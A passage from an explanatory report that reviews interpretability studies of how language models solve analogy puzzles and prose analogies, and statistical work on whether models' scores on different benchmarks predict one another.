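They copied the early heads' outputs for the last token of each finished row from this prompt into the first one. Those tokens are iac and ptest in both prompts, so if the heads carried only the tokens themselves, nothing should change. If they carried the roles, the model should now apply ABB to the first prompt and lean towards ixe. To measure this, let L(x) be the score the model gives to answer x before patching and L\*(x) the score after it:

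effect = [L\*(ixe) − L\*(ks)] − [L(ixe) − L(ks)]

A small set of early heads had a clearly positive effect. When the researchers removed the most important heads of any one stage, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Removing unimportant heads from the same layers did this only when nearly all the heads were gone. This is strong evidence that the model uses a general rule, at least for patterns of repetition. Yang and colleagues also found all three kinds of head in the eight other Gemma, Qwen and Llama models they tested, but not reliably in four versions of the much older GPT-2, which did poorly on the puzzles.

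Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, found the same three stages in three model families and could transfer the middle stage's output between prompts that shared no tokens.

Yang and colleagues then looked for the three stages in two more familiar tasks. One used letter strings in the ordinary alphabet, in which a letter moves forward or back by one. The other used word pairs, such as "impoverished : poor, courageous : brave, lazy : ?" (idle). They found all three stages in both tasks, but the heads involved were not always the same. For each task, the table shows the correlation between the heads' importance for one rule and their importance for the other, where 1 is a perfect match.

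| Stage | ABA and ABB | Next and previous letter | Synonyms and antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early: label the roles | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Middle: predict the next role | 0.54 | 0.57 | −0.63 |
| Late: find the token | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.46 |

In the middle stage, the heads that mattered most for synonyms tended to matter least for antonyms. Similar heads mattered for the made-up rules and the letter strings, but the heads for the word pairs were less similar to either set. Yang and colleagues conclude that the tasks share a general strategy, with some heads specialising in particular relations. So models seem to solve even short word analogies with partly different components from those they use for symbol puzzles. The researchers ran the ablation test only on the made-up rules, so we don't know whether removing the heads that solve those would also damage performance on the word analogies.

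### The same puzzle solved another way

Two models can solve the same puzzle by different methods. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB puzzles. These networks also developed early heads that labelled roles, but they completed the puzzles differently, by keeping the two tokens of the unfinished row in separate parts of the activation and, for one of the rules, gradually rotating the activation so that the other token reached the output.

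In another experiment, Li and Webb gave some tokens a fixed role throughout training, so that a token might appear only as an A. Accuracy on new puzzles of the same kind was close to perfect whether none or all of the tokens had fixed roles. Li and Webb then changed the role inside the network, much as Yang and colleagues had done by patching. When no tokens had fixed roles, the network switched to the opposite rule's answer 98% of the time, but when all of them did, it almost never switched. The networks trained with only fixed roles had apparently learned which tokens go where instead of a general rule, which could not be detected from their ordinary test scores.

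More varied training data usually made the general mechanism more likely to develop. This is some reason to expect general mechanisms in large language models, which learn from very varied text. But the variety in these experiments was in arbitrary tokens and simple rules, which is very different from variety in stories or business cases.

### One relation in several formats

If a model used the same process for puzzles and prose, we would expect it to represent a relation similarly whatever the question's format or language. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested this in four Llama and Qwen models, using seven simple relations such as antonyms and cause and effect. They presented each relation through open-ended questions in English and in another language, and through multiple-choice questions in English.

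They compared two ways of summarising a relation as a list of numbers. A *function vector* adds up the outputs of the heads that most influence the answer, as measured by patching. A *concept vector* adds up the outputs of the heads whose activity is most similar when the relation is the same, whatever the format. In three of the models, the top ten heads for each method had none in common, and in the fourth they had one.

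The researchers then added each vector to the model's activations as it processed an ambiguous prompt. The prompt mixed pairs of English opposites with translations into French and ended with the word "salty". Without an added vector, Llama 3.1 70B gave a 49% probability to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which answers the antonym vectors made more likely, and by how many percentage points.

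| Where the antonym vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open questions in French | "su" (+31) and "dou" (+27), which begin French words for "sweet" | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple-choice questions in English | An opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The function vector evidently encoded the question format as well as the relation. The vector from multiple-choice questions made the model more likely to output an opening bracket, as it would before answering (a) or (b). Concept vectors were more consistent across formats, but they usually had a weaker effect and did little unless the prompt already contained examples of the relation.

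Opiełka and colleagues conclude that models form abstract representations of relations, but that other, more format-specific components mostly produce the answers. This counts against the simplest version of the shared-process idea, because changing an open question to multiple choice is a much smaller step than going from a digit matrix to a page about drones. A looser version is still possible. When the researchers patched activations from open questions into multiple-choice ones, the same influential heads stood out as before. One set of heads may therefore handle several formats while carrying a different signal in each.

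In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, an earlier study of two Llama models, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) looked for concept vectors for "next" and "previous", the relations behind most letter strings. They found none that held across formats, although the larger model correctly gave the next or previous item in familiar lists, such as the days of the week, 98% of the time. They link the lack of such vectors to models' failures on shuffled alphabets. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found their three stages for letter strings in the same 70-billion-parameter model. The two results are compatible if the model labels roles within a puzzle but has no single representation of "next" that it can apply to any list. Opiełka and colleagues also searched only for simple, linear representations, so they could have missed a more complicated one.

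It also found that a model can represent the right relation and still give the wrong answer. This is a problem for anyone hoping to judge a model's reasoning from a probe.

### Word pairs and stories

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, come closest to comparing short analogies with prose. They studied word pairs and stories in open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models differed slightly between the two tasks because the stories required versions trained to follow instructions, and the Gemma model used for the stories was from a later generation.

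A typical word item was "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", with the answer "George Orwell". Lee and colleagues kept an item only if the model could name both books' authors and couldn't produce the answer when part or all of the first pair was missing. This excludes answers by association, which had complicated the tests on Dutch children's analogies.

The researchers first blocked the end of the prompt from receiving information from each earlier position. Blocking information from *Persuasion* made little difference, but blocking it from "Jane Austen" or *1984* in the middle and upper layers lowered accuracy considerably. By the time the model answers, the information it needs from the first pair seems to be stored at the position of "Jane Austen".

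To find out what information the activation for "Jane Austen" contained, they inserted it into a new prompt that asked how two things are related, and checked whether the model wrote "author of". In the middle and upper layers, the model often named the relation for items it had answered correctly, but much less often for items it had got wrong. Information about the people and books themselves was present in both cases, so the failures seem to involve a missing relation. However, the new prompt also contained the title *Persuasion*, so the model could have worked out the relation afresh from the title and the author.

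Models sometimes failed even when they had a good example of the relation. Lee and colleagues took items that a model had got wrong and replaced the first pair with one from an item it had got right, keeping the relation the same. Where this didn't help, they copied the activation of the second term ("Jane Austen") to the word "as", which links the two pairs.

| Wrong answers repaired | Gemma-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-2-13B |
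|---|---|---|---|
| By a new first pair | 38.4% | 35.6% | 32.3% |
| By patching, among the rest | 38.1% | 30.5% | 25.9% |
| In total | 61.9% | 55.3% | 49.8% |

Patching worked best when the copied activation was inserted into the early layers at the word "as", so that later layers could still use it. Lee and colleagues conclude that models often extract a relation but fail to apply it to the second pair. They note that for people, finding the relation is usually the hard part and applying it is fairly easy.

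The repair rates probably overstate how well the researchers located the fault. They tested only items the model had got wrong, so almost any change to the prompt would have corrected a few. The patching figures also come from whichever combination of layers worked best. Copying the activation of an unrelated name to "as" would show how much of the improvement came from the relation.

For the stories, Lee and colleagues used StoryAnalogy, the collection of very short stories by Cheng and colleagues. Each model had to choose between an analogous story and a distractor with similar nouns, and a question counted as correct only if the model chose the analogous story with the options in both orders. The Llama model was correct on 42% of the 360 questions, Qwen on 55% and Gemma on 61%.

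A probe on the Qwen model could tell analogous pairs of stories from pairs with a distractor 82.9% of the time, on average, in layers 20 to 30. McGovern and colleagues' probes did no better than chance, but on a harder task. Here, the distractors share nouns with the source and the analogous stories mostly don't, so a probe that only detected shared nouns could score well. Lee and colleagues left out the unrelated stories that were in the original questions. Telling analogous stories from those would have been a better test.

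They also measured how well the parts of two stories lined up inside the model. For each token in the source story, they found the token in the other story with the most similar activation, and counted the pair if each was the other's best match. The alignment score is this count divided by the length of the shorter story. In one example, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs", similar to the pairs expected under structure-mapping.

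When a model chose correctly, the source story's representations aligned better with those of the analogous story than with those of the distractor, especially in the middle layers. When it chose wrongly, the distractor aligned better in most layers. The alignment may help the model choose, or some distractors may resemble the source so closely that they raise the alignment score and separately mislead the model. Patching could distinguish these explanations, but Lee and colleagues used it only on word pairs, so the evidence that models use relational information is causal for word pairs but only correlational for stories.

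### A theory of feature resemblance

Two theoretical studies from 2026 ask how training could produce analogies in the first place. Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, define an analogical argument by two premises and a conclusion:

- *Similarity*: A₁ and A₂ share some known properties.
- *Attribution*: A₂ has a further property C.
- *Conclusion*: A₁ has C too.

In their example, a finch and a pika both have feathers, and a pika is a bird, so a finch is a bird. (A real pika is a furry relative of the rabbit, but the theory concerns only whether the model draws the conclusion.)

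There is a proof that a simplified transformer trained on both premises together will, with high probability, reach the right conclusion in every test case. The premises might be that a pika and a finch share one property and that the pika has a second, and the conclusion that the finch has the second property too. Training on the shared property gives the two animals nearly identical internal features. If a₁ and a₂ are the inputs for the pika and the finch, and V is the matrix that turns inputs into features, the cosine of the angle between Va₁ and Va₂ approaches 1. The model therefore also applies to the finch anything it then learns about the pika.

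Whether a model draws the conclusion depends on the order of training. It does so if it first learns that both animals have feathers and then that a pika is a bird. If it learns that a pika is a bird before it learns that a pika has feathers, it can fit all the facts and still fail to draw the conclusion.

The proof requires strong assumptions. The model has a single attention block followed by a linear layer, and the two parts train one after the other. Each prompt has only two tokens, such as "finch" and "is-a", and no two tokens resemble each other at the start. The similarity facts must also appear more often than the others, though Xu and colleagues report that equal numbers work in practice. They found the same general pattern in experiments on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

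A bigger limitation for prose is that the two animals share exactly the same property. Xu and colleagues say that their definition also covers analogies between pairs and is consistent with structure-mapping, but Gentner's first rule discards attributes such as having feathers. The theory also concerns facts learned in training, whereas the drone maker's problem is given in the prompt. Finally, the mechanism doesn't check whether the shared property is relevant to the one that carries over, so a model that worked only in this way would conclude that the drone maker will profit from spare parts because razor companies profit from blades.

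Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, studied something closer to Gentner's idea. They trained small transformers on two sets of different items with the same relations among them. The models learned to get from an item to its counterpart by adding one fixed vector, as in the parallelogram model of word analogies, but only after their internal representations of the two sets had taken on similar shapes. They also found signs of a similar alignment in pretrained language models, where it developed from layer to layer.

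### A test across formats

These studies neither show nor rule out that models use the same process for pattern-completion analogies and analogies in prose. The models studied are open and mostly small, with at most about 70 billion parameters, and the longest items are a few sentences. The strongest models of 2026 may work differently, particularly when they reason at length before answering.

A direct test would be to patch activations from a puzzle into a prose analogy. The ABA and ABB rules can both describe business models. If an engine maker supplies an airline and the engine maker pays for repairs, the pattern is ABA. If the airline pays, it is ABB. A researcher could give a model two ABA cases in prose, followed by "The drone maker supplies the farm, and repairs are paid for by". The model should answer "the drone maker". The researcher would then copy in the role labels from an ABB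 puzzle made of arbitrary tokens. If the model uses the same labels for puzzles and prose, its answer should change to "the farm". Labels from an ABA puzzle should not change the answer.

Failure would be harder to interpret, since Opiełka and colleagues found that the same heads can carry different signals in different formats. The researcher should therefore also remove the heads that solve the puzzles and test whether the model gets worse at choosing between the razor and jet-engine comparisons. The researcher would also need to check that the model can still answer ordinary questions about the same texts, since otherwise the decline might have nothing to do with analogy. If the model got worse only at the analogies, that would be good evidence that both tasks depend on the same process. If it still chose well, it probably has another way of comparing cases in prose, though this might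 only be a backup that it doesn't normally use.

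## Whether scores on one kind of test predict scores on another

Webb and colleagues took GPT-3's success with digit matrices as evidence about analogy in general. They relied on the fact that people's scores on different analogy tests tend to rise and fall together. Psychologists measure this with a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between people's scores on a wide range of ability tests at 0.45 to 0.50. Raven's matrices and verbal analogies both test what psychologists call fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Tests of the same ability usually correlate more strongly than other pairs, so the correlation between these two may be higher than the average, although verbal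 analogies also depend on vocabulary.

A correlation of 0.5 is useful but modest. If scores follow a bell curve, whichever of two people does better on one test will also do better on the other about two times in three, compared with one time in two by chance. The average also comes from standard ability tests, so it doesn't show whether good matrix solvers would have thought of the fortress story without a hint.

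Psychologists can predict a new person's score on one kind of test from their score on another because they have already given both kinds to many people. To do the same for a new model, we need results from many models on both kinds of test and a reason to think the new model resembles them.

### The first correlations between models' scores

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, compared 29 models, mostly from the GPT-3 era, on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying abilities, or factors, that could produce the observed correlations. It treats a model's score on test i as

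xᵢ = Lᵢ₁f₁ + Lᵢ₂f₂ + … + eᵢ

Here f₁, f₂ and so on are the model's abilities, each L is the weight of one ability in that test, and eᵢ is everything specific to the test. Three factors fitted best, and Burnell and colleagues interpreted them as reasoning, comprehension and predicting the next word. The correlation between reasoning and comprehension was 0.51, about the same as between two ability tests in people.

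This suggests that puzzle scores may predict performance on prose, but the individual correlations are odd. One pattern-matching task had two versions, one in abstract symbols and one in ordinary language, and scores on the two had a correlation of 0.76. Scores on the symbol version had a higher correlation, 0.90, with scores on a task that involved spotting toxic comments online.

Kearns (2025) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that scores on two tests of the same ability should correlate (convergent validity), and should do so more strongly than scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). If scores on a symbol puzzle predict toxicity detection better than they predict scores on the same kind of puzzle in words, we have little reason to say that the symbol puzzle measures reasoning in particular.

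Two models probably caused much of this pattern. On the reasoning factor, where the average is zero, two versions of InstructGPT scored 3.6 and 3.1. The next model scored 1.0, and none of the other 26 scored above 0.7. When two models are so far ahead of the rest, scores on any two tasks that both models do well on will be highly correlated.

Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample of 591 models from a public leaderboard, after removing thousands of near-duplicates. Across 12 tests, the average correlation was 0.73, and a single general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40% to 50% in people. The human figure is lower partly because people get tired and distracted and their tests are short, so their scores contain more random error, which lowers correlations. Psychologists correct for this by dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the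 two tests' reliabilities. With a reliability of about 0.8 for human tests, a correlation of 0.48 becomes 0.60. The models' tests had a typical reliability of 0.97, so 0.73 becomes only 0.75.

The scores did not fit the four separate abilities, like those in people, that Ilić and Gignac had expected to find. They had classed both HellaSwag, in which the solver picks the most plausible continuation of a short text, and a set of elementary mathematics problems as tests of fluid reasoning, but the correlation between the two was 0.45. HellaSwag correlated at 0.95 with Winogrande, which they had classed as a reading test. Both HellaSwag and Winogrande consist of everyday situations in prose. For these models, a test's subject matter seems to have mattered more than the kind of reasoning it was supposed to require.

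### How size can create a correlation

Larger models tend to be better at most things, and this can make two unrelated skills look related. Suppose that eight imaginary models get these scores:

| Small models | Puzzles | Prose | Large models | Puzzles | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | E | 60 | 60 |
| B | 30 | 50 | F | 60 | 80 |
| C | 50 | 30 | G | 80 | 60 |
| D | 50 | 50 | H | 80 | 80 |

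The correlation is zero among the small models, since those with 30 on the puzzles do as well on prose as those with 50, and it is also zero among the large models. Within each group, every score is 10 points from the group's average, and the group averages are 15 points on either side of the overall average of 55. The variance of each test is therefore 10² + 15² = 325. The covariance, which measures how far the two scores move together, is 15² = 225 and comes entirely from the difference in size. The correlation across all eight models is 225/325 = 0.69, nearly as high as Ilić and Gignac's average.

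A buyer could use the puzzle scores to choose between a small model and a large one, though the models' sizes would work just as well. The scores are no help in choosing between two large models.

Kearns estimated how much of the correlation between tasks in real data comes from model size, using 4,395 models and 19 tasks that ranged from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. For each task, Kearns fitted a curve that predicts a model's score from its number of parameters, then compared the models by how far each scored above or below the curve. With this adjustment, the average correlation between the models' rankings on two tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The model that did better of any two on one task would also do better on another about 73% of the time before the adjustment and 67% after it.

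So size accounts for some of the agreement between tests but not most of it. The rest may come from a shared ability, or from something else that makes a model better on tests in general, such as more or better training text than another model with the same number of parameters.

Kearns goes further, arguing that the general factor in earlier studies is mostly a stand-in for model size. In an ordinary factor analysis of the same data, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. In Kearns's version, which lets size influence the abilities, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. But this version also replaced the usual straight-line relationship between ability and score with an S-shaped curve. When Kearns used the curve without size, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 37%. The curve therefore seems to have split the general factor, and adding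 size made almost no difference.

Release dates can inflate correlations in the same way as size. The research group Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same subject and 0.68 for benchmarks in different subjects. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks whose results span many years tend to have higher correlations. One such benchmark covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

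Musker and colleagues' results suggest that scores on MMLU, a general benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, can separate strong models from weak ones at analogy but don't show which of the strong models will do well on harder analogies. Models' scores on the puzzle in which square, rectangle and circle stand for rows of letters rose with their MMLU scores, and the three best models came close to people. Those three, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 and Llama 405B, had similar scores on both tests. On the clothing puzzle, which can't be solved from the symbols alone, Claude 3 Opus did about twice as well as the other two.

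### How high scores can hide one

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a test that has become too easy can hide a real relationship. Here are five more imaginary models:

| Model | Hard puzzles | Easy puzzles | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 35 | 99 | 40 |
| K | 45 | 98 | 50 |
| L | 55 | 99 | 60 |
| M | 65 | 98 | 70 |
| N | 75 | 99 | 80 |

Scores on the hard puzzles predict the prose scores perfectly. The easy puzzles require the same skill, but scores on them have zero correlation with the prose scores because all five models get nearly everything right and the remaining differences are noise. Puzzles with shuffled alphabets are also becoming too easy to distinguish between models. GPT-5.4 solved 99.2% of those with one-place steps, so a much more capable model could hardly score higher.

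Stricter scoring can bring some of the differences back. Suppose a question counts only if a model answers it correctly five times in a row. If errors are random, a model that gets 99% right on a single try will score about 95%, and one that gets 98% right will score about 90%, so a gap of one point becomes about five. Similarly, counting only the problems that GPT-4 solved with the stories in both orders would lower its score on Lewis and Mitchell's far story analogies from 86% to 72%.

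Ceilings also complicate claims that models are becoming more specialised. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks and used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores (the first component) that captures the most variation between models. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 on. Krakauer takes this as a sign that models trained to reason at length have different strengths from other models.

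If so, a puzzle score would be a worse guide to other abilities now than it was in 2023. But the newest group contains only four models, which can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor and points out that benchmarks stop separating models once scores pass about 90%. The leading models have reached that level on one benchmark after another, which would weaken the correlations even if their abilities were as closely related as before.

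### Tests that go together in people

Using matrix scores to predict scores on other analogy tests relies on a grouping of abilities that psychologists derived from human scores. *CogArena* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such groupings fit models. It adapted 13 psychological tests into text and divided them into five groups, including working memory, cognitive control and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Across 55 open models, nearly all the correlations between tests were positive, but tests from the same group were only slightly more closely correlated than tests from different groups.

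As a further check, the researchers gave 12 models prompts that were each meant to help with one group of tests, and decided beforehand what result would count as confirmation. If a prompt for working memory helped only with the working-memory tests, that would suggest those tests draw on something in common. The prompts helped slightly more with their own groups, but not by enough to meet the criterion. When the researchers reworded the prompts, the effect was smaller and again fell short.

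In *CogBattery*, a later version of the study, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how 54 models from 23 families would score on each test. They left out one family at a time and first predicted each score from a general score based on the other 12 tests. They then added results on tests from the same psychological group. This reduced the error by 3.0%, but the 95% interval ran from a 5.9% increase to a 6.0% reduction, so it may not have helped. They also tried all 600,600 ways of dividing the tests into groups of the same sizes, and 14.6% of these did at least as well as the psychological grouping.

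To check whether this method could detect groups, they simulated models whose abilities were grouped about as strongly as people's. In 97 of 100 simulations, no more than 5% of the arbitrary groupings matched the right one. The result for real models is therefore fairly good evidence that these groups are weaker in models than in people, at least on these tests, although a direct comparison of models and people was inconclusive.

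For some pairs of tests, the correlation between scores differed a great deal between people and models. Recalling a string of digits and noticing when a letter repeats after two or three steps both test working memory, and their scores had a correlation of 0.32 in people and 0.08 in models. Scores on the digit task and the Stroop test, which requires naming a colour while ignoring a conflicting word, had a correlation of 0.06 in a small group of people and 0.44 in models.

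None of the 13 tests involved analogies, so we don't know whether models' scores on matrices also fail to predict their scores on verbal analogies. But Hou and colleagues show that we can't assume the two are correlated in models just because they are in people. The variation that the models' scores shared across tests largely reflected model size. The first component had a correlation of 0.80 with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

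### Matrices, with and without a list of answers

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave ten models puzzles in the style of Raven's matrices, 140 in pictures and 200 in text. Across six of the models, scores on the picture puzzles correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI 2, another test of finding abstract rules from a few examples. The picture-puzzle scores correlated at only 0.09 with the average of 11 general benchmarks.

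These correlations come from too few models to show that matrices predict scores on other puzzles but not much else. With six models, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.87 runs from about 0.2 to 0.99. With ten models, the interval for the 0.09 runs from about −0.6 to 0.7. Models also have trouble with pictures in general. They did better on the text matrices than on the picture matrices, whereas people found the text version much harder. A low score on the picture matrices may therefore mean that a model failed to see the shapes correctly, which has no bearing on analogies in prose.

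A comparison on the text matrices is more useful. Haznitrama and colleagues gave the same puzzles twice, once with eight possible answers and once with none, so that the model had to write the missing entry itself. These are the scores they report for three of the models:

| Model | With eight options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 69.0% | 55.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0% | 38.5% |
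| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 60.5% |

On the same matrix puzzles, GPT-5 came last of the three models when it could choose from a list of answers and first when it had to produce the answer itself. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the researchers had turned off extended reasoning in the other two models, which otherwise ran out of space before answering. If removing the list is enough to change which model does best on matrices, a matrix score is probably an even weaker predictor of which does best on prose problems, where the model has to supply the source, the mapping and the answer.

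### Four models tested on puzzles and stories

The test collections that Burnell, Ilić, Kearns, Hou and their colleagues analysed contain no analogies between stories or business cases, so the correlations they found are only indirect evidence about such analogies. Combining results from several of the experiments on analogy allows a more direct comparison for four models. All four had to choose between two far analogies for the stories of Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, where guessing would give 50%, but the puzzles were not the same for all four.

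| Solver | Type of puzzle | Puzzle score | Far stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | Simple letter strings in various alphabets | 48.8% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | Simple letter strings in various alphabets | 45.2% | 86% |
| People recruited online | Simple letter strings in various alphabets | 75.4% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | Short letter strings in invented symbols | 48% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Made-up ABA and ABB patterns | 95% | 85% |

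The story and puzzle scores for GPT-4 and for people come from Lewis and Mitchell, as does GPT-3's puzzle score. GPT-3's story score comes from Webb and colleagues. Inani and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Llama on the stories, Stevenson and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the puzzles, and Yang and colleagues tested Llama on the puzzles.

The first three rows can be compared directly because they used the same puzzles. GPT-3 did slightly better than GPT-4 on the letter strings but much worse on the stories. People did far better than GPT-4 on the letter strings but somewhat worse on the stories. In both comparisons, the letter-string scores would have predicted the wrong order on the stories.

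The original digit matrices would have given a better prediction, since GPT-4 did better than people on them, as it did on the stories. But it did much worse than people once Lewis and Mitchell had moved the blank. So the prediction depends heavily on which puzzle and which version one uses, and we can't tell in advance from the puzzles themselves which version will predict correctly.

These results are far too few to settle the matter. With four models, a correlation must exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant, and even then it would mean little here because the puzzles vary from row to row. The stories test also uses only 18 source stories, so the differences between 82%, 85% and 86% could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 scored 75% when Webb and colleagues gave it the same stories. The newest results don't help either, because Long and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on shuffled alphabets,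 while McGovern and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on stories.

Choosing between two stories is also much easier than the drone maker's task. On the two business problems, GPT-4 found the right solution every time it had a hint, but also claimed the wrong story in 29 of 30 trials. Neither its score of 45.2% on letter strings nor its 81.0% on digit matrices would have predicted both results.

A proper study would need about 30 models to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, which is roughly the figure for people. It would also have to separate what the puzzles predict from what any good benchmark predicts. Suppose that puzzle scores (P) and prose scores (S) have a correlation of 0.7, and that each has a correlation of 0.8 with a general benchmark (G). The partial correlation, which compares models with the same general score, is

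(r<sub>PS</sub> − r<sub>PG</sub> r<sub>SG</sub>) / √[(1 − r<sub>PG</sub>²)(1 − r<sub>SG</sub>²)] = (0.7 − 0.64) / 0.36 ≈ 0.17

In this example, puzzle scores appear to predict skill at prose analogies very well, but they add almost no information if the drone maker already knows each model's score on a general benchmark unrelated to analogy. She could choose her model by that benchmark alone.

A prose test with two business problems can show how people and models go wrong, but two problems are too few to rank 30 models reliably. Random error in such a test would pull the correlation towards zero even if the two abilities were closely related. The prose test would need dozens of problems, each with tempting wrong candidates like the razor comparison, because those candidates make matching difficult.

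### One general ability or many trained ones

Whether we should expect scores on pattern-completion analogies to predict scores on prose analogies depends partly on why models' scores on different tests rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations, which would produce much the same correlations. Models may have one deep ability that improves their performance on everything, or they may have many separate skills that developers work on all at once because customers want models that can do many things.

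If one underlying ability is responsible for both skills, a model that gets better at matrix puzzles should also get better at comparing businesses, even if nobody trained it to. If the skills are separate, it will improve only at what its developers work on. Developers can easily train a model on letter-string analogies, because a program can generate millions of them and check the answers. Training it on business analogies would be much harder, because nobody has a list of right answers.

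Epoch AI found slight evidence for separate skills. In its benchmark data, the first principal component accounted for about half of the variation. A second component, of borderline significance, mostly separated Anthropic's Claude models from OpenAI's. Compared with other models of similar overall ability, those at the Claude end were better at operating software and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. This matches Anthropic's focus on coding agents and suggests that extra training in one area doesn't automatically improve the others.

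Epoch AI suggests telling the two explanations apart by finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and that models haven't seen in training, then checking whether scores on it rise with general capability. Newly written business problems might work. But Epoch AI points out that outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual.
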